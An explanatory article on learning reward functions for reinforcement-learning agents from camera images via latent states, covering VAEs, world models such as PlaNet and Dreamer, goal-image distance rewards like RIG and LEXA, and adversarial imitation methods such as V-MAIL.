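# Learning reward functions from images through learned latent states

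## What does it mean to learn a reward function from images?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a room with a robot in it. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that scores how good the situation is. A reward function is the rule that produces this number. In most textbook problems, a programmer writes the rule by hand. In reward learning, people fit the rule to data instead, and the result is called a reward model. If the agent sees only through a camera, the reward model has to turn images into scores. In most methods, one network compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state, and a second function computes the reward from that vector.

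The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, write it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, where a state is a description of the situation so complete that nothing earlier helps to predict what comes next. A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability with which the agent picks each action in each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

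Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Learning then means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where γ determines how much future rewards count. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses γ = 0.997 for its agent DreamerV3, so a reward 231 steps in the future counts about half as much as the same reward now.

The policy learns what the designer wants only through R. If R rewards the height of a cup above the table, an arm that holds the cup over the shelf forever gets as much reward as one that puts it down. In a simulator, one line of code can fix this, because the simulator exposes the coordinates of every object. A robot that learns from camera images doesn't have these coordinates, so it has to compute its reward from what it sees. *ROLL* (2020) presents a method for such robots that starts from this difficulty. A colour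 image of 84 × 84 pixels is a list of 21,168 numbers, and nobody can write down the formula in those numbers that means "the cup stands on the shelf". Subtracting a picture of the desired outcome pixel by pixel doesn't help much either, since, as *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) notes, such distances usually fail to match meaningful differences between states. Some goals, such as a neatly folded towel, are easy for people to recognise but would be hard to define even with perfect coordinates.

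People supply three kinds of evidence about the reward. A goal image shows the desired outcome, and the reward measures how close the agent has come to it, so *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) makes the reward a function of both the state and the goal. Demonstrations show an expert doing the task, and the reward model learns to score behaviour like the expert's above other behaviour. In *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022), one version of the reward comes from an autoencoder and is high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere. Human judgements are labels, ratings or comparisons that people attach to images or clips. In *Learning Real-World Robot Policies by Dreaming* (2018), Piergiovanni, Wu and Ryoo marked the camera images in which a robot had reached its target and trained a network to recognise them. All three kinds of evidence cover a limited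 set of images, and the reward model has to score images outside that set.

### Why one image is not a state

A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point doesn't show whether the pendulum is swinging left, swinging right or hanging still. The next moment differs in each case, so by the definition above the photograph is not a state. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) notes that an image network cannot detect velocity from a single frame of an Atari game. Objects can also be hidden. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) tests its agent, PlaNet, on several tasks, including one where a cart balancing a pole can roll out of a fixed camera's view.

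This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state sₜ is hidden, and the agent sees only an observation oₜ drawn from a distribution p(oₜ | sₜ). A sensible policy then has to depend on the history of observations and actions, and a reward function may have to as well. For example, suppose the task is to catch a ball in a cup and keep it there. A frame of a ball at rest in the cup can be identical to a frame of a ball about to bounce out, so a reward computed from a single frame must be the same for both.

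The simpler of two common remedies is to stack frames. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari, took the last four game screens as input. Yarats and colleagues stack three consecutive colour frames, so a network can infer velocity from the change in position between two frames and acceleration from how that change differs across three. The stack of three already holds 63,504 numbers, but it contains no information about an object that slid behind a box twenty frames ago.

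The other remedy is to add memory with a recurrent network, which carries a vector from step to step and updates it with each new image. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* compared this with frame stacking on Atari games with a flickering screen. One network received ten stacked frames at once, and the other received one frame at a time and learned over the last ten steps, so both had the same history. The recurrent network was a viable alternative to stacking. Below, x stands for an image or a short stack of images.

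### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder maps an image x to a short vector z, the decoder maps z back to an image, and training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. If z has 32 numbers and the image has 21,168, the encoder has to compress the image. The input image is also the target, so training needs no labels.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, replaces the single vector with a probability distribution. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) assume that images arise in two steps. A random process first draws z from a prior distribution p(z), then draws an image x from a distribution p(x | z). The decoder network computes p(x | z). They choose a standard normal prior, in which the coordinates of z are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

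The encoder reverses this process by estimating which values of z could have produced a given image. The exact answer is the true posterior p(z | x), but computing it requires an integral over every possible z, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder therefore produces an approximation q(z | x), normally a Gaussian, by outputting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. From here on, "the posterior" means this approximation. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder and decoder as two coupled models, with the encoder an approximate inverse of the decoder.

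One step of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of images (100 in the 2013 experiments).
2. Run the encoder to get μ and σ for each image.
3. Draw noise ε from a standard normal and set z = μ + σ·ε.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute log p(x | z), which measures how well the decoded distribution fits the original image.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks to raise the training objective.

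The third step makes the method trainable. A random draw has no derivative, but moving the randomness into ε, outside the network, makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ. The error signal can then pass from the decoder back into the encoder.

The objective has two terms:

J = E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over z drawn from q(z | x). The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image more accurately. For a decoder with Gaussian output of variance 1, it equals minus half the summed squared pixel error, plus a constant. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. This term pulls the posterior for every image towards the prior.

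In the original VAE, β is 1 and J is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The gap between the two is exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) credits the later addition of an adjustable weight to Higgins and colleagues, who proposed values above 1. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) derives the same formula by maximising reconstruction quality while keeping the KL divergence below some limit δ. In this derivation, β is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. A higher β brings the latents closer to the prior but makes reconstruction worse.

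With a Gaussian posterior and a standard normal prior, the KL term needs no sampling. Kingma and Welling give the closed form, which for one latent dimension is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Take a dimension for which the encoder outputs mean 1 and variance 0.25. Then

KL = ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = ½ (0.25 + 1.386) ≈ 0.818 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so 0.818 nats is roughly 1.18 bits. Moving the mean away from 0 contributes 0.5 nats, and narrowing the distribution contributes the remaining 0.318. For a latent vector with many dimensions, the values for each dimension are added together.

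The KL penalty on a latent dimension is zero when the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1, but if it does so for every image, that dimension is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. Any dimension that carries information about the image therefore incurs a penalty. At β = 1 and with the unit-variance decoder above, encoding information at a penalty of 0.818 nats lowers the total loss only if it reduces the summed squared pixel error by more than 1.64. Neither the penalty nor the pixel error depends on any task, and z tends to omit details that reduce the pixel error too little to offset their penalty.

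Most users don't need the noise after training. Piergiovanni and colleagues and *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* both take the encoder's mean as the latent state, z = μ(x).

### Latent dynamics models

A VAE treats each image by itself. A latent dynamics model, or world model, adds time and actions: it predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, which also gives it the memory that single frames lack. The most influential design is the recurrent state-space model that Hafner and colleagues introduced with PlaNet, and its successors, the Dreamer agents, kept it. It splits the state into a memory vector hₜ and a random part zₜ:

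- memory: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- prior: p(zₜ | hₜ)
- posterior: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- decoder: p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

PlaNet needed both a deterministic and a random part in its model. A purely deterministic model predicts only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its errors, while a purely random model has trouble carrying information across many steps.

A plain VAE uses the same standard normal prior for every image, whereas the prior in a latent dynamics model is a learned prediction, different at every step, of the latent state before the next image is seen. The posterior is the estimate of that state after the image is seen. For example, when a robot arm pushes a block towards the edge of a table, the prior for the next step spreads over "still on the table" and "falling". After the next image is seen, the posterior concentrates on one of the two. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World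 Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which presents DreamerV2, describes the whole model as a sequential VAE with the transition predictor as its temporal prior.

The objective keeps its shape, now summed over time steps:

J = Σₜ ( E[log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)] − β · KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)) )

The KL term measures how much the new image changed the prediction. Minimizing it trains the prior to predict the posterior, but also pulls the posterior towards the prior. This second effect can be harmful, because the prior's predictions are poor early in training and because latents can become easier to predict by leaving out most of the image. DreamerV2 therefore puts a weight of 0.8 on improving the prior and 0.2 on restraining the posterior. DreamerV3 uses weights of 1 and 0.1, and switches both terms off whenever the divergence falls below one nat.

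A good prior lets the model predict latent states without new images. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that DreamerV3's dynamics model learns to match the encoder's output without needing the observation, which makes imagined sequences possible. DreamerV2 simulates 2,500 of these sequences in parallel on a single graphics processor, each 15 steps long, without generating any images. PlaNet chooses its actions by adding up predicted rewards along such sequences. A reward function that takes latent states as input can be applied to imagined sequences directly, but it will also have to score latents that no real image produced.

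PlaNet and the Dreamer agents contain a reward predictor, a network trained to predict, from the latent state, the rewards that the environment supplies at every step. This is not reward learning in the sense meant here, because somebody has already written the reward function. When the reward is unknown, a function of the latent state takes the same place in the architecture, but it is trained on goal images, demonstrations or human judgements.

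Later models have kept the basic design. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latents with sets of discrete categories, and DreamerV3 ran on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists successors such as TransDreamer and STORM, which replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses DreamerV3 to represent the family.

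### The two-stage scheme

With an encoder in hand, learning a reward from images comes down to two lines:

z = e(x)

r = f(z)

Here e is the encoder of a VAE or a latent dynamics model, and f is the reward function on latents. With a dynamics model, z also includes the memory vector, so e takes the history as well as the current image as input. The first stage fits e to a large set of images that carry no information about the task. The second stage fits f to the evidence about the reward.

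Piergiovanni and colleagues let a small wheeled robot move at random around an office and stored 40,000 images from 400 runs. They trained a VAE on these images, together with a model of how the latent state changes with each action. After training both models, they marked the images that showed the goal and trained a network R to output the reward from the latent state. The robot's policy could then learn entirely from imagined sequences, with R as the only source of reward. A goal image can make this separate reward training unnecessary. *ROLL* describes earlier work in which the reward is f(z) = −‖z − z_g‖², where z_g is the encoded goal image. That function has no parameters to fit, so the encoder alone determines which situations receive a high reward.

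The reward function f can depend only on information that the encoder e preserves. If e maps two images x₁ and x₂ to the same latent state z, then f(e(x₁)) = f(e(x₂)) for every possible f, regardless of its size or how many labels people provide. For example, if a small red lamp indicates whether a machine is running, and the encoder discards the lamp, no reward function on z can reward switching the machine off.

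In practice, z can preserve a feature to varying degrees, and the lamp may shift z by only a tiny amount. If the slope of f is nowhere steeper than K, two latents at distance d can differ in reward by at most K·d, so f must be very steep for a tiny shift to change the reward much. Steep functions take more labels to learn, and they amplify any noise in z. Even if z fully preserves a feature, the learned reward may still be wrong, because f may rely on something else that varied with that feature in the labelled images.

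One response is to keep training e. A frozen encoder instead keeps the weights of e fixed while f learns. This takes less compute, keeps the latents stable, and lets one encoder serve many different rewards, but f can't recover information lost in the first stage, so the choice of encoder matters a great deal. In *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features*, Michlo, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) froze several encoders and ran the same learning algorithm on top of each, on a task of crossing a small grid. Over 30 runs, encoders trained with an extra loss that keeps successive moments close together in latent space outperformed the standard VAE variants.

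In joint training, the reward error flows back through f into e. DreamerV3, for example, trains the same weights on image reconstruction and reward prediction. A lamp of four pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, but if it predicts the reward, the reward error trains the encoder to keep it. But this requires plenty of reward data. Yarats and colleagues report that on a simulated walking task, a standard agent that learned from pixels using the task signal alone, with no reconstruction term, reached an average return of 33. The same algorithm reached 974 when it received the true state.

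Their main experiments compare ways of combining the two parts. They first trained a β-VAE on images from a random policy and froze it, then tried updating it at intervals as the policy improved. More frequent updates produced better policies, but these still performed worse than policies trained on the true state. Next they used the errors of the policy and value networks to train the encoder as well. This made training unstable, especially at large β, and the results were worse than when the two parts were trained separately. They traced the problem to the random sampling in the VAE and the changing error signal from the policy. After they made two changes to the method, joint training worked and matched the best agents of the time on these tasks.

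So joint training can keep features that a frozen encoder would lose, but it is fragile. These experiments also measured policies trained with a reward that the simulator supplied at every step. A few hundred images labeled by a person give the encoder far less to learn from, which is an argument for freezing e when the reward has to come from people.

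## When is distance to a goal image a usable reward?

To supply a goal image, someone only has to arrange the scene as they want it and photograph it. The reward at each step is the negative distance between the current image and that photograph. Whether this reward works depends on how the distance is measured.

### Pixel distance

A black image contains a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, and the goal image shows the same square further along the same row. When the square is 4 pixels from its goal position, the two images differ in 32 pixels, because 16 are white that should be black and 16 are black that should be white. The images also differ in 32 pixels when the square is 40 pixels away, so an agent that pushes the square from 40 pixels away to 4 pixels away sees no change in its reward. The difference shrinks only over the last 4 pixels, to 24, 16, 8 and finally 0.

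*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) reports the same thing for a ball in a simulated U-shaped maze, filmed from above. In one successful run, the ball reached its goal after 4 seconds. The pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until then, and it never fell to zero afterwards because no two frames matched exactly.

A robot arm in the image makes pixel error even less reliable as a reward. Suppose the arm covers 300 pixels. With the arm in its goal position and the square in the wrong place, the image is wrong in 32 pixels, but with the square in place and the arm elsewhere, it can be wrong in 600. Hiding the misplaced square behind the arm also lowers the error from 32 to 16, because the 16 stray white pixels disappear. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and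 colleagues (2020) mapped the pixel error for many positions of an object in a simulated scene and found a false minimum far from the goal, caused by this kind of occlusion.

### RIG: distance between latent states

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* measures the distance between latent states instead. Its method, RIG, trains a single policy that takes a goal as an extra input, so that a user can later hand it a new goal image without further training. It works as follows:

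1. A random policy moves the robot and stores the camera images: 100 for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for each of the other tasks, which include pushing pucks and opening a door.
2. A VAE with β = 5 trains on these images. Values between 1 and 10 worked.
3. The algorithm encodes the training images and fits a Gaussian to their latents, with one mean and one variance per dimension. This fitted prior replaces the standard normal, which the real latents never match exactly.
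4. Each episode starts with a practice goal z_g drawn from the fitted prior. The policy receives z and z_g and picks actions.
5. Each action earns the reward r = −‖z′ − z_g‖, where z′ is the latent state of the next image.
6. The policy learns from stored steps, some of them with a new goal, and every few episodes the VAE trains further on a mixture of old and new images.

The "imagined" goals are the practice goals, which no camera recorded and nobody has to think of. RIG trains the VAE further because the encoder gives arbitrary latents for situations that the random policy never reached. RIG remains weak in areas it rarely visits.

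Replacing the goals of stored steps, known as relabelling, lets the algorithm learn more from each hour of robot data. A stored step contains z, the action, z′ and the goal at that moment. The goal doesn't affect how the action changes the physical state, so the algorithm can swap in another goal, recompute the reward and train on the result. If an arm was supposed to push a puck left but pushed it right, it has produced a good example of pushing right. An earlier technique, hindsight experience replay (HER), takes the new goals from states that the same episode reached later. RIG takes half of its new goals from these later states and half from the fitted prior, and in simulated pushing this mixture clearly outperformed either source alone.

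To isolate the reward, the paper kept the rest of RIG fixed and compared three definitions:

- latent distance, −‖z − z_g‖
- a "log probability" reward, which divides the squared error in each latent dimension by the encoder's variance σ² before adding up
- pixel error between the current image and the decoded goal

On the simulated pushing task, over five runs each, latent distance did far better than the log-probability reward and learned faster than pixel error. The paper reports these results only as learning curves. It suggests that very small variances may have spoiled the log-probability reward. Each squared error is divided by the encoder's variance for that dimension, so an error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum if σ = 1, but 25 if σ = 0.1. A dimension with a very small variance can therefore outweigh the others.

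When a real robot arm pushed a puck, RIG left it 4.5 cm from its goal on average over 15 test runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. RIG needed about 25,000 steps to reach this accuracy. HER with pixel error left the puck 14.9 ± 5.4 cm away, but it also received raw images as input and had no goals from a prior, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reward. The puck's true position was unknown during training, so the learning curve shows only that the latent distance fell. The hand measurements at the end show that the puck moved as well.

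### Equal latent distances and equal progress

For −‖z − z_g‖ to guide an agent well, reducing the latent distance by one unit should mean the same amount of progress everywhere. The VAE objective doesn't ensure this, because neither of its two terms involves actions or time.

The objective tends to place images that look alike close together in latent space. During training the encoder adds noise to z, so the decoder often receives a latent that could just as well belong to a neighbouring image, and reconstruction error increases least if neighbours look alike. In the maze, a ball just left of the wall looks almost the same as a ball just right of it, yet the ball has to travel all the way round to get from one position to the other. Conversely, an arm can swing across the picture in a few steps and change hundreds of pixels.

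The agent may then get a higher return by staying where it is. Suppose the ball is at latent distance 1 from the goal, on the wrong side of the wall, and every state on the way round is at distance 2. With RIG's discount factor of 0.99, staying put forever gives a return of −100. A detour of n steps that ends at the goal gives −200·(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is better only if n is at most 68. If the detour is longer, waiting at the wall is optimal under this reward.

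Florensa and colleagues raise this objection against RIG and train an embedding in which distance is meant to equal the number of steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal observation and 0 otherwise. If the goal is still h steps away after an action, that action is worth γʰ, where γ is the discount factor, and taking the logarithm base γ recovers h. They build this form into the network, so the distance between two embedded images has to approximate the number of steps between them. The method still had trouble with goals deep in the other leg of the maze.

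A more controlled test comes from Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. Their agent, LEXA, learns a latent dynamics model and trains its goal-reaching policy on imagined sequences. They ran it with two rewards. One was the cosine similarity between the current latent state and that of the goal image. The other was minus the output of a network trained to predict how many steps separate two images. The shares of test goals reached were:

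| Benchmark | Goal images | Latent similarity | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | body poses of a two-legged robot | 73.1% | 36.7% |
| Quadruped | body poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| RoboBins | an arm and two blocks | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| RoboKitchen | an arm with a kettle, cabinets and switches | 6.0% | 37.5% |

When only the robot's own body matters, looking similar to the goal is nearly the same as being close to it, and using latent similarity spares the agent from learning a distance from scratch. When the scene contains objects, latent similarity puts too much weight on the arm. The arm is easy to move into place, so the policy matches the arm and ignores the blocks. Measuring distance by the number of steps needed to reach the goal corrects this, because the arm can return to any position within a few steps. LEXA's latents came from a model that predicts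 the effects of actions, so learning the dynamics alongside the images was not enough to make plain latent similarity track progress.

Tian and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept a planner and its video prediction model fixed and changed only the score for predicted outcomes. A learned shortest-path distance beat the Euclidean distance between VAE latents on every object-pushing task. On a real drawer, the planner succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at opening and 7 of 10 at closing with the learned distance, compared with 5 and 0 with pixel error. Moving the arm to its position in the goal image can reduce pixel error without closing the drawer.

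The learned distance was trained to be sensitive to objects, using pairs of images in which the arm was in a similar position but the objects probably weren't. This made it worse for positioning the arm itself. When the task was only to move the real arm to a given place, the learned distance left it 14 cm off on average, compared with 6.6 cm for pixel distance. So pixel distance can be the better choice when only the robot has to move.

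Other methods keep the latent distance but change the encoder or how the distance is used. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) trains a VAE together with a locally linear dynamics model, so that latents change consistently over time. *Wish you were here* (2021) starts from an encoder that aligns recordings of the same task by stage. It gives a reward of 1 if ‖z − z_g‖ is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so only short distances need to be reliable. Some methods still use plain latent distance to a goal image, such as robot planning with V-JEPA 2, a large video model that Meta released in 2025.

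### The 2019 baselines and the exact-match reward

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) used two latent rewards as baselines: the cosine similarity between the latents of an ordinary autoencoder, with negative values set to zero, and RIG's reward, from a VAE with β = 5. In the hardest task, the agent had three pushes to bring a simulated rope of 15 links into the shape shown in the goal image. Neither baseline learned to do this with reasonable accuracy, while an agent whose reward came from the rope's true position did. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in some parts of the learned latent space, which lead the agent to seek out states where the reward is high although the rope is not at its goal.

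This result shows that success with rigid pucks doesn't guarantee success with something as flexible as a rope, but it doesn't overturn RIG's results with pucks. The VAE here trained at the same time as the agent, so the reward kept shifting, and the practice goals did not come from the VAE's prior. Each method was also run only twice.

Their own method gives a reward of +1 if the next image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise, with no learned distance. Two camera images are practically never identical, so without relabelling the agent would practically always receive −1. The algorithm therefore replaces the goal in 45% of the training samples with the image that the action produced, which makes the reward +1. In another 45% it uses a later image from the same episode, and in the remaining 10% it keeps the original goal. The values that the agent learns fall steadily as the number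 of steps to the goal increases, so they still provide a measure of progress.

The rule is this strict because false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. A false positive rewards a state that isn't the goal, which teaches the agent to go there. When a false negative withholds the reward from a state that is good enough, the agent can still learn from other good states. Lin and colleagues checked this on an arm-reaching task by flipping rewards at random. The agent still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased.

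Exact matching produces many false negatives, some of which can be filtered out using the agent's value estimates. For episodes of 50 steps, the discount factor γ is 0.98. An agent that stays at the goal gets a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, and one that first misses it once gets at most −1 + 0.98·50 = 48. If a sample has a reward of −1 but the agent estimates its value at above 49, the label is probably wrong and the algorithm discards the sample. On the rope task, an agent trained with this filter performed close to one with access to the true state.

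Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from exact matching. Suppose the best policy needs 20 steps to reach some acceptable state, and no acceptable state is more than 3 steps from any other. A policy that aims for the exact goal image then reaches an acceptable state within 23 steps. But the policy has to reproduce everything in the image. If a clock on the wall shows a time that won't recur, no sequence of actions leads to the goal image and the bound gives no guarantee. The claim that exact matching has no false positives assumes that an image determines the state, but a single frame often doesn't.

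### What a goal image cannot express

A goal photograph shows a definite value for every visible property, including those the person doesn't care about, such as the time on a clock, and nothing in it marks them as irrelevant. Suppose three latent dimensions encode the position of a cup, the position of the arm and the daylight. If the cup is off by 1 and everything else matches, the distance is 1. If the cup is exactly right, but the arm is off by 1.5 and the daylight by 1, the distance is √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8, so the failure gets the higher reward. Measuring distance by the number of steps needed to reach the goal helps with the arm, which is quick to put back. But a heavy box that somebody moved after taking the photograph would still add a lot to the distance, even if the person doesn't care where it is, because pushing it back takes many steps.

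A goal image also doesn't show how much each part of the goal matters to the person. Suppose it shows a cup on the shelf and a plate in the rack, and the robot has time to move only one. The person may care much more about the plate, but the reward will favour whichever object changes z more when it moves. That depends on the encoder, so changing only the encoder might make the robot choose the other object.

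A goal image also doesn't show how the robot should reach the outcome. Since the return adds up the distances at every step, the reward does favour routes that bring z close to z_g early. But if the quickest route knocks a glass off the table and out of the camera's view, the final image still matches and the agent isn't penalised. A rule such as "keep away from the glass" concerns the images along the way, so a picture of the outcome can't capture it.

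*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (RIG) suggests demonstrations or language as more flexible ways to set goals. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, one policy turns an instruction such as "move blue puck onto landmark" into a latent goal, and another policy, trained as in RIG, pursues it. The user no longer needs to supply a goal image. But the policy that interprets instructions was trained on a hand-written reward computed from the true positions of the pucks.

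## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations seen as images?

A goal photograph shows only where to end up, whereas a demonstration also shows how to get there. If a person carries a cup around a glass in every recording, the recordings contain evidence that the glass matters. Inverse reinforcement learning turns such evidence into a reward function. It assumes that the expert behaves as well as possible under some unknown reward, and it searches for a reward under which this is true. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, write the search as

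maxᵣ ( E_expert[r] − max_π E_π[r] )

For a candidate reward r, the first term is the reward the expert collects and the second is the reward the best policy for r would collect. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates for π, so the difference can't exceed zero. It equals zero exactly when the expert's behaviour is optimal under r.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of 0 in every state also brings the difference to zero, because every policy is optimal under it. Doubling a correct reward doesn't change which policy is best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any bounded function of the state, doesn't change the order of the policies. The added terms cancel in pairs in the discounted return and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount. Demonstrations can't distinguish between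 these rewards, however many there are.

Doubling or shifting the reward does little harm, since the best policy stays the same. Rewards that agree on the demonstrations but disagree elsewhere are a bigger problem. If the shelf is red in every recording, "the cup is on the shelf" and "the cup is on something red" both explain the expert's behaviour, but they lead to different actions in a room with a blue shelf and a red chair. More demonstrations do help here, because a single recording of the expert putting the cup on a blue shelf rules out the second reward.

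An encoder can create an ambiguity that more recordings don't remove. For example, an expert might press a machine's off switch only when a red lamp shows that the machine is running. If the encoder discards the lamp, the expert's presses seem random when judged by the latents. The same encoder would also discard the lamp from any further recordings.

### Adversarial inference in latent space

Most methods for images avoid solving the search above in full for each candidate reward. They train a discriminator, a classifier that tells expert behaviour from the agent's, and use its output as the reward. Ho and Ermon introduced this scheme in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. On latent states, the discriminator D(z, a) takes a latent and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to maximise

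E_expert[log D(z, a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(z, a))]

So D should be close to 1 on the expert's data and close to 0 on the agent's. Write ρ_E(z, a) for how often the expert visits a pair, with later visits discounted, and ρ_π(z, a) for the same quantity under the agent's policy. The best possible discriminator is then

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The agent receives log D as its reward. If the expert visits a pair four times as often as the agent does, D is 0.8 and the reward is −0.22. If the agent visits it four times as often, D is 0.2 and the reward is −1.61. The agent therefore shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. The discriminator then trains again on the new behaviour, and the two steps alternate. With an ideal discriminator, this reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the agent's distribution of visits differs from the expert's.

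When the agent matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is −0.69 everywhere. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so a new agent trained from scratch on this saved discriminator would have nothing to learn from. Real training stops before this point, but the final discriminator still mostly compares the expert with the last version of the agent. If the agent learned early in training not to drop the cup, recent data contains no dropped cups, and nothing keeps their score low. A new agent will drop cups again, and the reward may no longer discourage this.

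Han and colleagues cite this collapse to a constant as a reason to train the reward on all of the agent's past episodes. Suppose the expert always ends with the cup on the shelf, while 40% of the agent's stored episodes end there and 60% end with it on the floor. The best discriminator gives the shelf 1/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71 and the floor 0, even if the current agent never fails. Using past episodes makes the reward more useful after training, but the objective now compares the expert with a mixture of old policies. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues point out in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* that matching the expert is no longer guaranteed.

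When the demonstrations are images, a strong discriminator can tell them from the agent's images by some trivial detail. If it is always certain, D is near 0 for everything the agent tries, and small improvements go unrewarded. Using latents instead of raw images removes some of these details. An autoencoder can supply the latents, as Tucker and colleagues showed with video games. Many methods also constrain the discriminator, by penalising large gradients or, in the variational discriminator bottleneck, by limiting the information that reaches it.

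### V-MAIL: a discriminator inside a world model

The method of Rafailov and colleagues, V-MAIL, appeared in 2021 and places the discriminator inside a latent dynamics model of the PlaNet and Dreamer type. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the images and actions.
2. The dynamics model trains on these sequences and on the demonstrations, with the usual reconstruction and KL terms.
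3. The encoder turns the demonstrations into sequences of expert latents.
4. The policy acts inside the model and produces imagined latents.
5. The discriminator trains to tell expert latents and actions from imagined ones.
6. The policy trains to raise the sum of log D along imagined sequences.

The objective requires fresh data from the current policy, which is slow to collect on a robot. Imagined sequences supply this data quickly, so V-MAIL doesn't need to use data from older policies instead. The reward also trains on the kind of latents it will score. But the expert's latents come from the posterior, which is conditioned on an image, while the agent's come from the prior, which isn't. If the two differ systematically, the discriminator could separate them by that difference alone. The KL term in the dynamics model helps prevent this by keeping the posterior and prior close.

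A bound shows what an inaccurate model costs. Let α be the largest error in the model's predictions of the next state, measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap between the expert's return and the agent's is at most

R_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV + α·R_max/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest true reward for a step and D_TV is the distance between the expert's visits and the agent's imagined visits. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can collect more than 100. The factor on α is 10,000, so a model that is wrong by only 0.001 per step already allows a loss of 10. This is a worst case, but it explains why V-MAIL keeps collecting real data to correct the model.

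To extend the argument to images, Rafailov and colleagues prove that an agent that matches the expert in latent space also matches it in the true state. The proof requires that z contain everything the history reveals about the state. The lamp example above does not meet this requirement, so an agent that leaves the machine running can have exactly the expert's latents while its true states always differ from the expert's.

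V-MAIL was tested on five simulated tasks: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker, car racing, a robot claw that turns an object, and a hand that rotates two balls in its palm. It was compared with DAC and SQIL, two methods that have no dynamics model, both trained with augmented images. On the cheetah and the walker, DAC and SQIL learned faster at first but became unstable, while V-MAIL nearly reached the expert's level. V-MAIL also nearly matched the expert in car racing after about 200,000 steps with 10 demonstrations, and it solved the claw task in under 100,000 steps. On the ball task, where the policy controls 26 dimensions, only V-MAIL made any progress, though it stayed far below the expert's level.

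A single demonstration was almost enough for the cheetah task but not for the walker task. In another comparison, the policy learned from real data alone, and the dynamics model supplied only the latents. This version was more stable than learning from pixels but 30% less sample-efficient than V-MAIL, so both the latents and the imagined data contribute.

V-MAIL's most striking results are on new tasks. In one test, the model trained on a walker that stood and ran, then received 10 demonstrations of walking and no further access to the environment. V-MAIL reached 92.7% of the expert's return, compared with 26.8% for behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly and infers no reward. In another test, a claw had to turn a four-pronged object clockwise after training on three-pronged objects in both directions and a four-pronged one anticlockwise. V-MAIL reached 97.9%, compared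 with 8.3% for behaviour cloning.

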